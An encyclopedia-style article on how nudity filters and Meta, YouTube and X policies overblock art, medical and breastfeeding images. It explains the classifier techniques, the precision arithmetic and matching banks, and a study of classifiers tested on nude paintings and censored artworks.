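# Overblocking of art, medical and educational images by nudity filters

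## What nudity filters do and which rules they enforce

A nudity filter is any automatic system that blocks, hides or demotes material because it appears to show nudity or sexual content. Social media companies run nudity filters on the pictures and videos users upload. Schools and workplaces buy web filters that act on whole sites, and companies that offer image generators use nudity filters to check a picture before the user sees it. Most of these systems depend on an *NSFW classifier*, a model that scores how likely an image is to be "not safe for work" (here, the term covers only sexual content). These systems also catch paintings, breastfeeding photographs, guides to checking one's own body for cancer, and sex education. *Overblocking* means blocking material that the rule permits, or that a well-drawn rule would permit.

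That definition covers two faults that need different remedies, and it is sometimes hard to tell which has occurred. On 15 March 2026, Mother's Day in the United Kingdom, the British model Erin O'Connor posted two black-and-white photographs of herself on Instagram, naked and eight and a half months pregnant. The fashion photographer Nick Knight had taken them in 2014. SHOWstudio's *Expecting* (2014), the gallery where they first appeared, presented them as nude portraits in the manner of Richard Avedon's work of the 1950s. Instagram removed the post, and its parent company, Meta, told O'Connor she had breached the nudity guidelines, according to The Independent's *Erin O’Connor says Instagram deleted Mother’s Day pregnancy photo* (2026).

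O'Connor complained, and part of the British press took up the story. Meta restored the post two weeks after it was first published, marked it "sensitive" within minutes, and removed it again shortly afterwards, as the Hungarian news site 444 reported. Meta then told O'Connor that the content "may contain nudity". That wording is consistent with an automatic flag, but it does not prove that software made the decision. According to Politis' *Model Accuses Instagram Of Double Standards Over Removed Pregnancy Photos*, Meta gave no clear explanation for the second removal. Speaking at the National Gallery in London, O'Connor called the treatment a double standard because far more sexualised pictures of women circulate on the same platforms every day. She asked for clearer rules that consider context and for faster human review of appeals.

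Her two requests correspond to the two faults. An *enforcement error* occurs when the system blocks material that the written rule allows. An *overbroad rule* blocks material that its purpose gives no reason to block, even when moderators apply it correctly.

In 2021, Instagram removed a picture of British reality television star Louise Thompson's naked, pregnant belly after other users reported it. In The Independent's *Made in Chelsea’s Louise Thompson ‘shocked’ as naked baby bump removed*, a spokesperson for Facebook, now Meta, admitted the mistake and said that "this kind of image is absolutely allowed on Instagram". This was an enforcement error, so correcting it required no rule change. Whether the same is true of O'Connor's photographs depends on the wording of Meta's rule. If they broke it, a better classifier or a quicker appeal would not have helped her, and her objection is to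 the rule itself.

### Meta's nudity standard

Facebook and Instagram both follow Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy, which centers on a list of body parts. Meta removes photographs, videos and digital images of adults that show genitals, an anus, buttocks in close-up, or female (but not male) nipples. This applies even if pubic hair or a digital overlay covers the genitals. Meta also removes videos that focus on a person's crotch, breasts or buttocks if the person did not know they were being recorded.

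A parallel list covers sexual activity in detail. For instance, squeezing a female breast breaks the rule only if a grabbing motion with curved fingers both leaves marks and clearly changes the breast's shape, and breastfeeding is exempt even then.

The exceptions depend on why someone is sharing the picture. Meta allows female nipples when the woman is breastfeeding or taking part in a protest. It also allows nudity in medical and health contexts (including mastectomy scars, birth and self-examination for cancer), in what it calls "real-world art", in images of famine, genocide and war crimes, and occasionally in satire. For educational, medical and awareness-raising material, the intent must also be clear, and showing it is partly up to the person posting. A photograph of a breast with no caption has a weaker claim to an exception than the same photograph beside instructions for finding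 a lump.

Meta also has more choices than leaving a picture up or taking it down. The standard provides for four outcomes.

| Outcome | What Meta assigns to it |
|---|---|
| Removal for everyone | Photographs and digital images that show the listed body parts outside the exceptions; photorealistic images of explicit sexual activity, even in a medical context |
| Adults only, with a warning label | Real-world art in which nudity is the focus; nudity in the context of gender confirmation surgery; nudity in images of famine, genocide or war crimes |
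| Adults only | Near nudity, such as a body with only an object or a digital overlay in front of it; images that focus on the crotch, buttocks or female breasts; real-world art of sexual activity outside a medical context |
| Warning label only | Genitals, anuses, close-ups of buttocks or female nipples in a medical or health context, such as birth, cancer self-examination or a tattoo over a mastectomy scar |

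Breastfeeding and protest images have no row of their own in the table of categories, but Meta says in its introduction that it sometimes puts a warning screen or an age limit on them too.

Meta has changed its nudity rules many times and publishes the older versions below the current one. An early version banned visible genitals without exception, and later versions added exceptions for birth and health. More recent changes have mostly made the rules stricter. Meta raised the minimum age for seeing near nudity from 16 to 18. It used to require only a label on pictures of gender confirmation surgery and now shows them only to adults. The same photograph can therefore be permitted at first and restricted later, so whether a block was an enforcement error depends partly on its date.

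O'Connor's photographs do not fit neatly into any of the exceptions. Her nipples were visible, according to the Korean daily *Seoul Shinmun*, and she was neither breastfeeding nor protesting. Meta lists birth and the moments after it among its health examples, but not pregnancy. On a literal reading, the pictures belong in the top row of the table, and both removals correctly applied a rule that may be too broad. But Meta briefly showed the pictures behind a warning, as it prescribes for medical and health images. Perhaps a reviewer thought a body a few weeks from labour was close enough to birth. If that reviewer was right, the second removal was an enforcement error. According to *Seoul Shinmun*, Meta responded to the case by restating the general rule and its exceptions, so outsiders cannot tell which reading it holds.

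### Art by medium, and advertising

Meta's exception for art probably does not cover Knight's photographs of O'Connor, because Meta separates art from other nudity by medium. Its examples of real-world art are photographs of paintings and sculptures. A photograph of a painted nude therefore counts as art, while a photograph of a nude woman counts as photorealistic imagery, whoever took it. If Knight had painted O'Connor in the same pose, with the same parts of her body in view, Meta's rules would have let adults see the painting behind a label. Meta also removes digital images of nudity, including art, whether or not they look like a real person.

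O'Connor told her audience at the National Gallery that galleries everywhere hang sensual and erotic images of women. Most of the works on display there are paintings, which Meta's rules treat differently from photographs. Meta gives examples of real-world art but no full definition, so some cases are unclear. For example, a visitor's snapshot of a framed nude photograph in an exhibition is a picture of an artwork, but it is also a photograph of a naked person.

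Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* page for advertisers is stricter than the ordinary standard of the same name, and forbids nudity in advertisements even where that standard permits it. Female nipples may appear in medical, health or breastfeeding contexts, but only in advertisements aimed at adults. A cancer charity can post a photographic guide to testicular self-examination, with a label, but cannot pay to promote the same photographs. A clinic can advertise breastfeeding help with a picture of a nursing mother, but only to adults. The rules for art are less clear. Meta writes in the overview that it makes certain exceptions for art and health in advertisements, but its detailed list has an exception for health and breastfeeding and none for paintings, so a museum following the list would leave nudes out of its advertisements.

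Meta's stricter rules for ads matter beyond commerce because health services and museums often depend on paid promotion to reach people who do not already follow them. Whether Meta allows a picture depends on whether someone is posting it or paying to distribute it, and on how old the viewers are.

### Meta's reasons, and the rules that have victims

Meta gives two reasons for restricting adult nudity. Some people may be sensitive to it, "particularly due to cultural background or age". Meta also removes sexual imagery by default to prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage content, and it restates this default in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. These are different kinds of reasons, and two terms help to distinguish them.

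A *victimless prohibition* is a ban on material or conduct that need not harm any identifiable person. The ban applied to O'Connor is an example, because she was an adult who posted photographs of herself. Calling a rule victimless doesn't mean it is a bad rule, since many defensible rules forbid acts that usually hurt nobody.

An *indirect benefit* is a benefit that a rule brings other than by preventing harm in the case at hand. Taking down O'Connor's post could not protect her from having her pictures shared against her will. But a moderator who looks at an unknown nude often cannot tell whether the person in it agreed to its publication, or whether she is 19 or 17. If the company removes all such pictures, it also removes the stolen ones. Meta does not spell out this reasoning, though its talk of a default implies something close to it. The appeal to viewers' sensitivity instead concerns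 a benefit to people who would rather not see the picture, and that benefit, if any, is as present in O'Connor's case as in any other.

Doubts about victimless prohibitions do not apply to rules against child sexual abuse images or *non-consensual intimate imagery*, which means real or fabricated sexual images of a person made or shared without that person's consent. In both cases there is a victim, usually the person in the picture, and removing the image protects that person directly. Meta keeps these rules in separate documents. Its standard on child exploitation covers nude images of children, and its *Adult Sexual Exploitation* standard bans intimate images shared without the consent of those they show.

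The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, covers both kinds of rule. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, apparently AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Another user reported the video and told the Board that it impersonated a friend without her consent. Meta's automated system flagged the post the day after it was published, but nobody at the company reviewed it until the Board asked.

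Meta's specialists then considered the video under both standards. Under the nudity standard they found no nudity, but because the woman's movements drew attention to her crotch they restricted the video to adults. Under the exploitation standard Meta asks for three things:

- the image is non-commercial and comes from a private setting;
- the person in it is nude or nearly so, engaged in sexual activity, or in a sexually suggestive pose;
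- some signal shows a lack of consent, such as a vengeful caption, a police record or media report, or a complaint from the person depicted.

Meta saw no signal of that last kind and left the video up. The Oversight Board overruled Meta and required it to remove the video, reasoning that an AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default.

Meta told the Board during the case that it removes images that violate the nudity standard even if the person depicted consented. This applies even when the model has signed a release or runs the account. Under the exploitation standard, by contrast, the decision depends on consent. Meta does adjust the breadth of a rule to its purpose in at least one respect. It said that it counts lingerie in a private setting as near nudity only when looking for non-consensual images, and that it uses a narrower definition in the nudity standard to avoid removing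 benign pictures.

### Rules that turn on purpose or consent

YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* defines violations by purpose rather than by a list of body parts, banning explicit content "meant to be sexually gratifying". Nudity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. The same policy covers filmed, illustrated and animated material, so the medium matters much less than it does at Meta. YouTube can remove a video or restrict it to signed-in adults. In choosing between the two, it considers factors such as whether breasts or genitals are the focal point, whether the pose is meant to arouse, and how long the shot lasts.

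YouTube may also allow sexual content whose primary purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic. In its own example, a documentary on breast cancer may show nude breasts, but clips cut from the same film to arouse viewers are not allowed. A reviewer or a program has to infer the purpose, so YouTube asks uploaders to supply context in the title and description. It warns that footage of childbirth or breastfeeding without such context may fall outside the exception. A pregnancy portrait like O'Connor's would have a better chance under this policy than under Meta's, but the outcome would depend more on judgement, and two reviewers could disagree.

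Since 2024, the written policy of X, formerly Twitter, has allowed users to post adult nudity and sexual behaviour if it is consensually produced and distributed, labelled, and not prominently displayed. Euronews' *Musk's X updates policy* (2024) described the change as formalising what Twitter had already tolerated. Users are largely responsible for the labelling, and X's *Your media settings* asks those who regularly post nudity to switch on a setting that marks their media as sensitive. The classifier then has to find nudity that users failed to mark, rather than decide what may stay up.

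### Measuring a filter against its rule

Engineers judge a filter by how well its decisions match the rule it enforces. Suppose users upload 10,000 images, of which 100 break the rule. *Prevalence*, the share of all material that breaks the rule, is then 1%. (Companies sometimes count views instead, so a forbidden image that nobody sees doesn't add to prevalence.) The classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the company chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. With a threshold of 0.8, the system removes an image that scores 0.83 and leaves up one that scores 0.79.

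Suppose that at this threshold the filter flags 90 of the 100 forbidden images and 198 of the 9,900 permitted ones. Its *recall*, the share of forbidden images that it flags, is 90%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of permitted images that it flags, is 2%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged images that are forbidden, is 90 out of 288, or about 31%.

The last two figures describe the same mistakes but leave very different impressions. The filter wrongly blocked only one permitted image in fifty, which sounds tolerable, but more than two thirds of the images it blocked were permitted. This happens because there are so many more permitted images than forbidden ones that a small fraction of them outnumbers the real violations. A claim about a filter's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these figures it refers to and how common violations were in the test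 material.

All of these measures count a decision as correct if it matches the written rule, so they register only enforcement errors. If a classifier had flagged Thompson's picture, that would have counted as a false positive. If the literal reading of Meta's standard is correct, blocking O'Connor's photographs counts as a true positive, and engineers who improve the filter's recall will block more pictures like them.

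## How a classifier scores an image and decides to block it

Suppose a clinic posts a photograph of a woman pressing three fingers against her bare breast, with a caption on how to feel for a lump. Meta allows such a picture behind a warning label. Before anyone at the company looks at it, software turns the file into a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. A classifier computes a score from the grid. If the score is above the threshold, the platform removes the picture, covers it with a label, hides it from minors or sends it to a human reviewer, depending on which action it chose in advance.

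*NSFW Classifier*, a page of instructions from the chip company NVIDIA, covers one of the classifiers that are free to download. NVIDIA lets users set the threshold and advises them to look through a sample of scores first. It calls the score a probability, meaning the probability of a label that the model's developers chose, and the calculation doesn't use any platform's rules.

Since the 1990s, developers have built nudity classifiers in four main ways. Each measures a feature that tends to appear in forbidden images, and each fails when a permitted image has the same feature.

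### Counting skin

*Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) describes an early program that relied on colour. Human skin has little texture, and blood and melanin limit it to a narrow range of hues, so the program marked every pixel whose hue, saturation and smoothness matched skin. If the marked areas covered at least 30% of the picture, the program searched them for long, straight shapes that might be limbs and tried to assemble these into a pair of limbs or a trunk with two thighs. If it succeeded, it reported a possible nude.

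The researchers tested the program on 138 pictures of naked people and 1,401 others. The skin stage alone flagged 86% of the nudes and about 7% of the other pictures, including close-up portraits, wood and animal fur. *Naked People Skin Filter* explains that small areas of skin such as faces pass the colour and texture tests and fail only because they cover too little of the image, so moving the camera closer is enough to change the result. With the limb stage added, the program wrongly flagged only 3.4% of the other pictures, but it found just 52% of the nudes. Some close-ups showed no arms or legs, so it could not assemble a body. The program might have let the clinic's photograph through for the same reason, which would have been correct only by accident.

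*A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (Emon, 2020) proposes a simpler rule for checking pictures before they reach a server. It counts a pixel as skin if, among other conditions, the red value is above 95 and exceeds the green value by more than 15. If the picture contains no face, the rule classifies it as nude when skin makes up more than 38% of all pixels. If there is a face, it does so when the face accounts for less than 15% of the skin. Emon added the face test because older rules misclassified portraits as nudes.

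The rule classifies the clinic's photograph, cropped to the chest, as a nude. It does the same with a bare baby lying on its front with its face hidden, if its back fills half the frame, and with a swimmer whose face makes up a tenth of the visible skin. Erin O'Connor's pregnancy portraits would pass because they are black and white. The red and green values in a grey pixel are equal, so the rule finds no skin. Emon acknowledges this gap but considers black-and-white pictures rare in apps and on the web.

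Meta's standard concerns particular body parts. A picture can show those parts and still contain less skin than an ordinary beach photograph, so a filter could not apply the standard just by measuring skin more accurately.

### Learning from labelled pornography

A *convolutional network* learns from examples which patterns matter. It passes small grids of adjustable numbers, called weights, across the image. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later layers to larger shapes, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label. Developers run the network on thousands of labelled pictures and adjust the weights after each batch to bring the scores closer to the labels.

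These networks score very well on the image collections they learn from. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) compared several networks on three public collections using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The best network scored 0.99 on a collection with two labels, "safe" and "adult". The paper concluded that the models barely differed any more and that the field needed a more finely graded test.

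It also found that the labels were unreliable. Two of the collections have an intermediate label, "sexy". In the first, it covers bikinis, lingerie, cleavage and explicit nudity, while in the second it excludes explicit nudity. A network trained on the first collection learns to give a woman in a bikini and a naked woman the same label, although most platforms treat them differently.

The network measures how closely an image resembles a set of pictures collected as pornography, compared with a set collected as ordinary. If the ordinary set holds mostly landscapes and clothed people, a bare breast is enough to distinguish the two sets, and nothing in the training requires the network to learn a finer distinction. A clinical photograph of a breast is then classified as pornography, however long the training lasts. Adding clinical photographs to the ordinary set would help, but someone has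 to think of each such category and find enough examples.

Classifiers also tend to do worse on images from sources other than their training data. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested NudeNet, a popular free classifier trained on about 160,000 images labelled by software. NudeNet's F1 score was only 0.62 on sexual images gathered from the web and a gallery of AI-generated pictures.

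### Comparing pictures with words

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, made it possible to build a filter with few labelled examples or none. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned pictures from the internet so that a picture and its caption would get similar embeddings. A filter can then compare any picture with any phrase by treating their embeddings as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

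According to Qu and colleagues, the filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion stores the text embeddings of 20 sensitive concepts, including "nude", "sexual" and "sex", each with its own threshold. The filter computes a new picture's embedding and blocks the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. Other developers keep CLIP's image network and train a small classifier on top of it, as in the model in NVIDIA's instructions. One research team needed only 800 labelled pictures to train such a classifier for five kinds of unsafe image. In Qu and colleagues' test, the Stable Diffusion filter scored 0.79 on sexual images and the two CLIP-based classifiers about 0.75, all well above NudeNet.

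People use the word "nude" for life drawings and marble statues as well as for pornography. A picture's closeness to "nude" measures how likely people are to describe it that way, and many permitted pictures fit the description. Closeness to a single sensitive concept is enough for a block, so the clinic's photograph is blocked even though it is closer still to the phrase "breast examination".

### Reading a picture against a policy

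A *vision-language model* takes a picture and text as input and answers in text, so an operator can include the platform's written rules in the request. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents an image filter of this type, gives a template with a list of harmful categories, a detailed definition of each, and a request for the category and a reason in under 30 words. In the sample answer, the model classifies a picture as sexual because it "contains visible breasts and a black heart-shaped tattoo". A reviewer applying Meta's rules would want to know whether the tattoo covers a mastectomy scar, because Meta allows the picture with a label if it does.

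The operator still needs a number to compare with a threshold. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) describes one way to get it. The method rewrites vague rules in objective terms, drops those irrelevant to the picture, and splits the rest into preconditions. A rule on nipples might become "the picture shows a woman's nipple" and "she is not breastfeeding". The method then takes the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, corrects them for bias, and uses them as a score. It uses step-by-step reasoning as a deeper check.

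Giving the model more of the policy reduces overblocking. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which they had first labelled by hand under Bluesky's own policy. The posts covered threats, gore and rudeness as well as nudity. Given only the short definitions of each label, 242 words in all, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged. Bluesky's full policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's, by the same count, has 26,000, so the result may not carry over to a policy as long as Meta's.

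Two models can also apply the same policy differently. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 often applied the label "porn" to adult material that Google's Gemma 4 labelled "sexual". When Majumdar and colleagues asked the models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, each model cited about half of the 177 rules. The score from such a system therefore depends on the model as well as the rule, and a platform that switches models may change its enforcement without changing its policy.

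This design used to be too expensive for most platforms. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to classify 1,000 images with OpenAI's GPT-4V, which took 50 minutes. Majumdar and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.5 over all 4,000 posts for between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy they included. Gemma 4, which anyone can run on their own hardware, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy included.

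### What the pixels leave out

Even a perfect description of what an image shows would not always establish why it was posted or whether the person in it consented. If an account that sells pornography copies the clinic's photograph, the two posts contain identical pixels, but YouTube's policy could allow the clinic's post and forbid the copy because the policy depends on purpose. Any classifier that takes only the image also gives a photograph the same score whether the woman in it posts it herself or a former partner posts it without her consent. Details such as a hospital bed or a gilt frame sometimes show the setting, but a tight crop removes them.

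Captions can supply some of the context that an image lacks, and vision-language models can use them. Instructions for finding a lump are good evidence of a medical purpose, and Meta treats a vengeful caption as one sign that a picture was shared without consent. But the person who posts the picture also writes the caption, so a seller of pornography can paste in a clinic's text. Relying heavily on captions therefore makes a filter easy to fool, but it will block the clinic's pictures if it gives captions little weight.

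Models often fail to use such context even when they have it. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports a test of six models on 428 harmless image-text pairs, each designed so that either the image or the text might look unsafe on its own. The best model wrongly flagged 42.5% of the pairs. The pairs were not specifically about nudity, but an image of a bare breast above medical instructions presents the same kind of problem.

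If neither the picture nor the caption settles the matter, the sensible response is to ask for more information. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when that is necessary. It broke the published rules of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and gore into 93 elementary rules, and matched these with 2,166 cases of image and text. In some cases the evidence settled the outcome. In others the outcome depended on information missing from the post, namely whether the audience included children, or whether the purpose was medical, educational or a matter of public safety. The models had to classify each case as one kind or the other. The best of ten scored 64.5 out of 100 on an averaged F1 measure, where random guessing on a two-way choice would score about 50. A platform therefore cannot yet rely on the model to pick out doubtful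 pictures for a person to review.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 images and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are forbidden. A classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 4,750 of these and 9,950 permitted images, so its precision is about 32%. In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

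If only 0.1% of the images were forbidden, the same classifier would catch 950 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others, and its precision would fall below 9%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. The middle row below shows the classifier just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same million images.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Forbidden images missed | Permitted images flagged | Precision |
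|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 3% | 50 | 29,850 | 14% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 250 | 9,950 | 32% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 1,990 | 67% |

Moving from the threshold in the middle row to the lower one catches 200 more forbidden images but blocks 19,900 more permitted ones, about 100 for each extra forbidden image caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Reducing both kinds at once requires a better classifier.

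Published tests can hide this problem because they usually contain many more violations than real traffic does. In a larger trial of the 1996 approach, described on a web page also called *Finding Naked People*, Fleck and Forsyth ran their program on 4,854 pictures, 565 of them nudes. It found 43% of the nudes, and 57% of the pictures it flagged were nudes. But nudes made up 12% of that collection. If they had made up 0.5% and the error rates had stayed the same, about 5% of the flagged pictures would have been nudes.

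Majumdar and colleagues' results show the same effect in a current model, Gemini 3.5. Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84% broke the rules, and the model's precision was 88%. Among random posts, 2.7% broke the rules, and its precision was 55% under the same policy.

A false positive rate also depends heavily on which permitted material is in the test. By those figures, Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless posts in the random sample. Among the posts that Bluesky had labelled, annotators judged about 163 of 1,000 harmless, and the model's precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly two thirds of those. The 1% in the worked example is likewise an average over a million pictures, most of them of food, pets and clothed people. The rate for breastfeeding photographs or nude paintings could be many times higher without raising the average much, because they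 are a small part of the total.

Meta reports precision far above 32%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines enforcement precision as the share of removals that were correct, and Meta put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. To reach 91% without losing recall, the classifier in the middle row could wrongly flag only about 470 permitted images in the million, a false positive rate of 0.05%. However, Meta's figures cover all its policies and every kind of removal, so they do not give the precision of a nudity classifier.

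### Matching banks

Platforms reuse past decisions instead of scoring every upload from scratch. A *matching bank* stores a fingerprint, or *hash*, of each image the company has already ruled on. When a user uploads a picture, software computes its hash and looks for a match in the bank. As the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital-rights group, understood Meta's system, a bank is used to recognize known pictures, not to judge new ones.

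The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) is the best public account of how this goes wrong, although the case did not involve nudity. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that reworked the national police crest to show three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to an image bank for criminal organisations. Three people had viewed the post by then.

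Meta told the Board that human reviewers choose the images for a bank, and that for this policy two reviewers had to agree before adding an image. Each bank covers a policy or part of one. Meta can set it to delete matching pictures, put a warning screen over them, or leave them up if reviewers banked the image as harmless. Meta can check new uploads against a bank or search everything already on the platform for matches, so it could remove a 2020 post in 2022.

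The bank removed identical copies of the cartoon across Facebook, and 215 users appealed. Reviewers upheld 210 of those appeals, yet the image stayed in the bank. The successful appeals had set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had acted on it. Meta removed the cartoon from the bank only after the Board selected the case. The Board also found that Meta did not measure how accurate its banks were for each policy.

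A classifier's mistakes are less consistent than a bank's. Two photographs of the same statue from different angles can get different scores, and one may fall below the threshold. With a bank, one wrong decision applies to every copy of an image, including copies that users posted long before. Banks are even less sensitive to context than classifiers. If a reviewer rightly removes the clinic's photograph from a pornographic account and banks it, the clinic's own copy matches too. Meta could also use banks to prevent overblocking, by putting a museum's most frequently blocked paintings into a bank of images to leave alone.

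### Meta's use of language models in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for review. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation by adults as the review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. A model can often detect an offer or request for sex from the words alone, so this result is little evidence of how well the systems judge breastfeeding photographs. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently outperforms existing methods. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

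Meta's one published result for nudity itself is that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to large language models, which it deployed "to close enforcement gaps". Closing gaps means catching more forbidden pictures, which improves recall. Prevalence does not count permitted pictures that a filter removed, so it would also fall if Meta had only lowered its thresholds and blocked more of everything.

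The size of the fall is also uncertain. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, said the company would start using AI to measure prevalence in its next reports, so figures from before and after that change may not be comparable. A change in measurement had already affected the figures in late 2025, when Instagram's prevalence for nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples.

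## Paintings, sculpture and art photography

A filter's overall false positive rate may not show how often it wrongly flags nude art, so Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on art separately in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*.

They used three free models: NudeNet, which did poorly in Qu and colleagues' comparison; OpenNSFW2, a version of Yahoo's classifier; and Private Detector, from the dating company Bumble. The campaign group Don't Delete Art supplied 143 contemporary nudes, by almost 80 artists, that social media platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. Two thirds were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The team added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online collection of mostly paintings, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table shows the share of each set that each classifier flagged as unsafe.

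| Classifier | Censored works | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It flagged less nudity of every kind, and raising NudeNet's threshold could produce a similar result. NudeNet flagged almost as few WikiArt nudes and caught far more pornography. OpenNSFW2 did worse than NudeNet on all three sets.

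Riccio and colleagues counted every flagged artwork as a mistake because they assumed all art is safe. They started from a dictionary definition of pornography as material made to arouse, and they acknowledge that any such distinction is too simple. Instagram bans nude photographs even when they are art, so flagging many of the censored works would correctly apply its rule. The figures of 21.5% to 47.9% therefore mix enforcement errors with the effects of a rule that may be too broad, and they do not report results for photographs separately.

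The WikiArt figures are closer to an enforcement error rate, because Meta permits photographs of painted nudes. Even so, a flag does harm only if the platform then removes or hides the picture, and Meta's software also has to detect a painted nude before it can add a warning label.

The censored set also held only works that a platform had already acted against and whose makers had then gone to a campaign group, so the rates don't apply to contemporary nudes in general. Yet all three classifiers passed 55 of the 143 works. Riccio and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have improved since the removals, or that platforms use stricter models or policies than the free ones. A reviewer acting on another user's complaint would explain some of these removals equally well. The companies don't let outsiders test their models, so the researchers could not determine which explanation is right.

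### Which nudes the classifiers flagged

Two of the classifiers flagged WikiArt's female nudes more often than its male ones. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. Both differences were statistically significant. OpenNSFW2 flagged female and male nudes at similar rates, 35.0% and 35.7%, but it flagged far more art than the other two.

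WikiArt has about four times as many female nudes as male ones. Even if a classifier treated the sexes alike, as OpenNSFW2 nearly did, about four out of five of the paintings it wrongly flagged would show women. A museum that looks only at its own blocked posts would see the same imbalance and could easily mistake it for bias in the software.

The filters flagged older art more often. OpenNSFW2 flagged 50.8% of female nudes made before 1800 and 20.6% of those made since 2000. NudeNet's rate was highest for the early nineteenth century, at 13.4% of female nudes, and was 7.9% for those made since 2000. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that networks trained on photographs react to images that look like photographs, and that painters before the twentieth century more often aimed for lifelike flesh, while many later painters flattened or distorted the body. That would also fit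 the high rates for the censored set, which is the most recent but mostly photographic.

All three classifiers agreed in flagging 81 of the WikiArt nudes. Eleven of these were by Zinaida Serebriakova, a Russian painter of realistic nudes and portraits, who had 53 works in the collection. At the average rate, she would have had one or two among the 81. Amedeo Modigliani, who simplified and elongated his figures, had 54 works in the collection and three among the 81. Riccio and colleagues conclude that some styles are more likely to be censored than others. Chance is not a plausible explanation for Serebriakova's high count, but they did not record pose, cropping or subject, so something other than style could be responsible.

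The five works that every classifier flagged were no more explicit than the 55 that every classifier passed, but in those five the body tended to be in the middle of the picture, with fewer objects around it. Five pictures are too few to establish a pattern. If the pattern holds, a plain studio nude is more likely to be flagged than an equally explicit figure in a crowded room.

### Retraining the classifiers, and adding text

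An obvious remedy is to train the classifiers on more art. Riccio and colleagues continued training all three on most of the WikiArt nudes, labelled safe, and most of the pornography, labelled unsafe. For testing, they kept back 145 pictures from each set and all 143 censored works.

The retrained models correctly classified more than 95% of the WikiArt and pornography test pictures, but retraining barely helped with the censored works. The share of these that NudeNet passed went from 65.3% to 64.3%, and OpenNSFW2's share rose from 52.1% to 57.9%. Private Detector's fell from 78.5% to 57.9%, because learning to catch the pornography it used to miss also made it stricter with art.

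The paper concludes from this that visual information might not be enough to separate the censored art from pornography. A simpler explanation is that the art used for training was mostly painted and the pornography was photographed, so a network could get nearly everything right by learning to distinguish paint from photographs. That would not help it classify a nude photograph by an artist. Testing which explanation is correct would require retraining the models on a few thousand art photographs, which the team did not have.

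(A filter that had learned only this distinction would, as it happens, enforce Instagram's rule rather well.)

The team then tried CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in a common space. They wrote five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Nude Portraiture", and five for pornography, such as "Porn" and "Obscene Nudity". The best-performing version adds up a picture's similarity to the phrases in each group and classifies the picture as safe if the art total is higher. Stable Diffusion's filter stores only sensitive concepts, so a picture's similarity to art can't offset its similarity to those concepts.

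This method passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, and it caught 82.8% of the pornography. It did better than the original Private Detector on all three sets. It flagged fewer than half as many censored works as the original NudeNet but missed about four times as much pornography (17.2% against 4.2%). None of the missed pornography showed intercourse. Most of it showed women in refined poses and careful lighting, so the method may pass images partly because they look polished, and it might be less useful to artists who work with rough snapshots.

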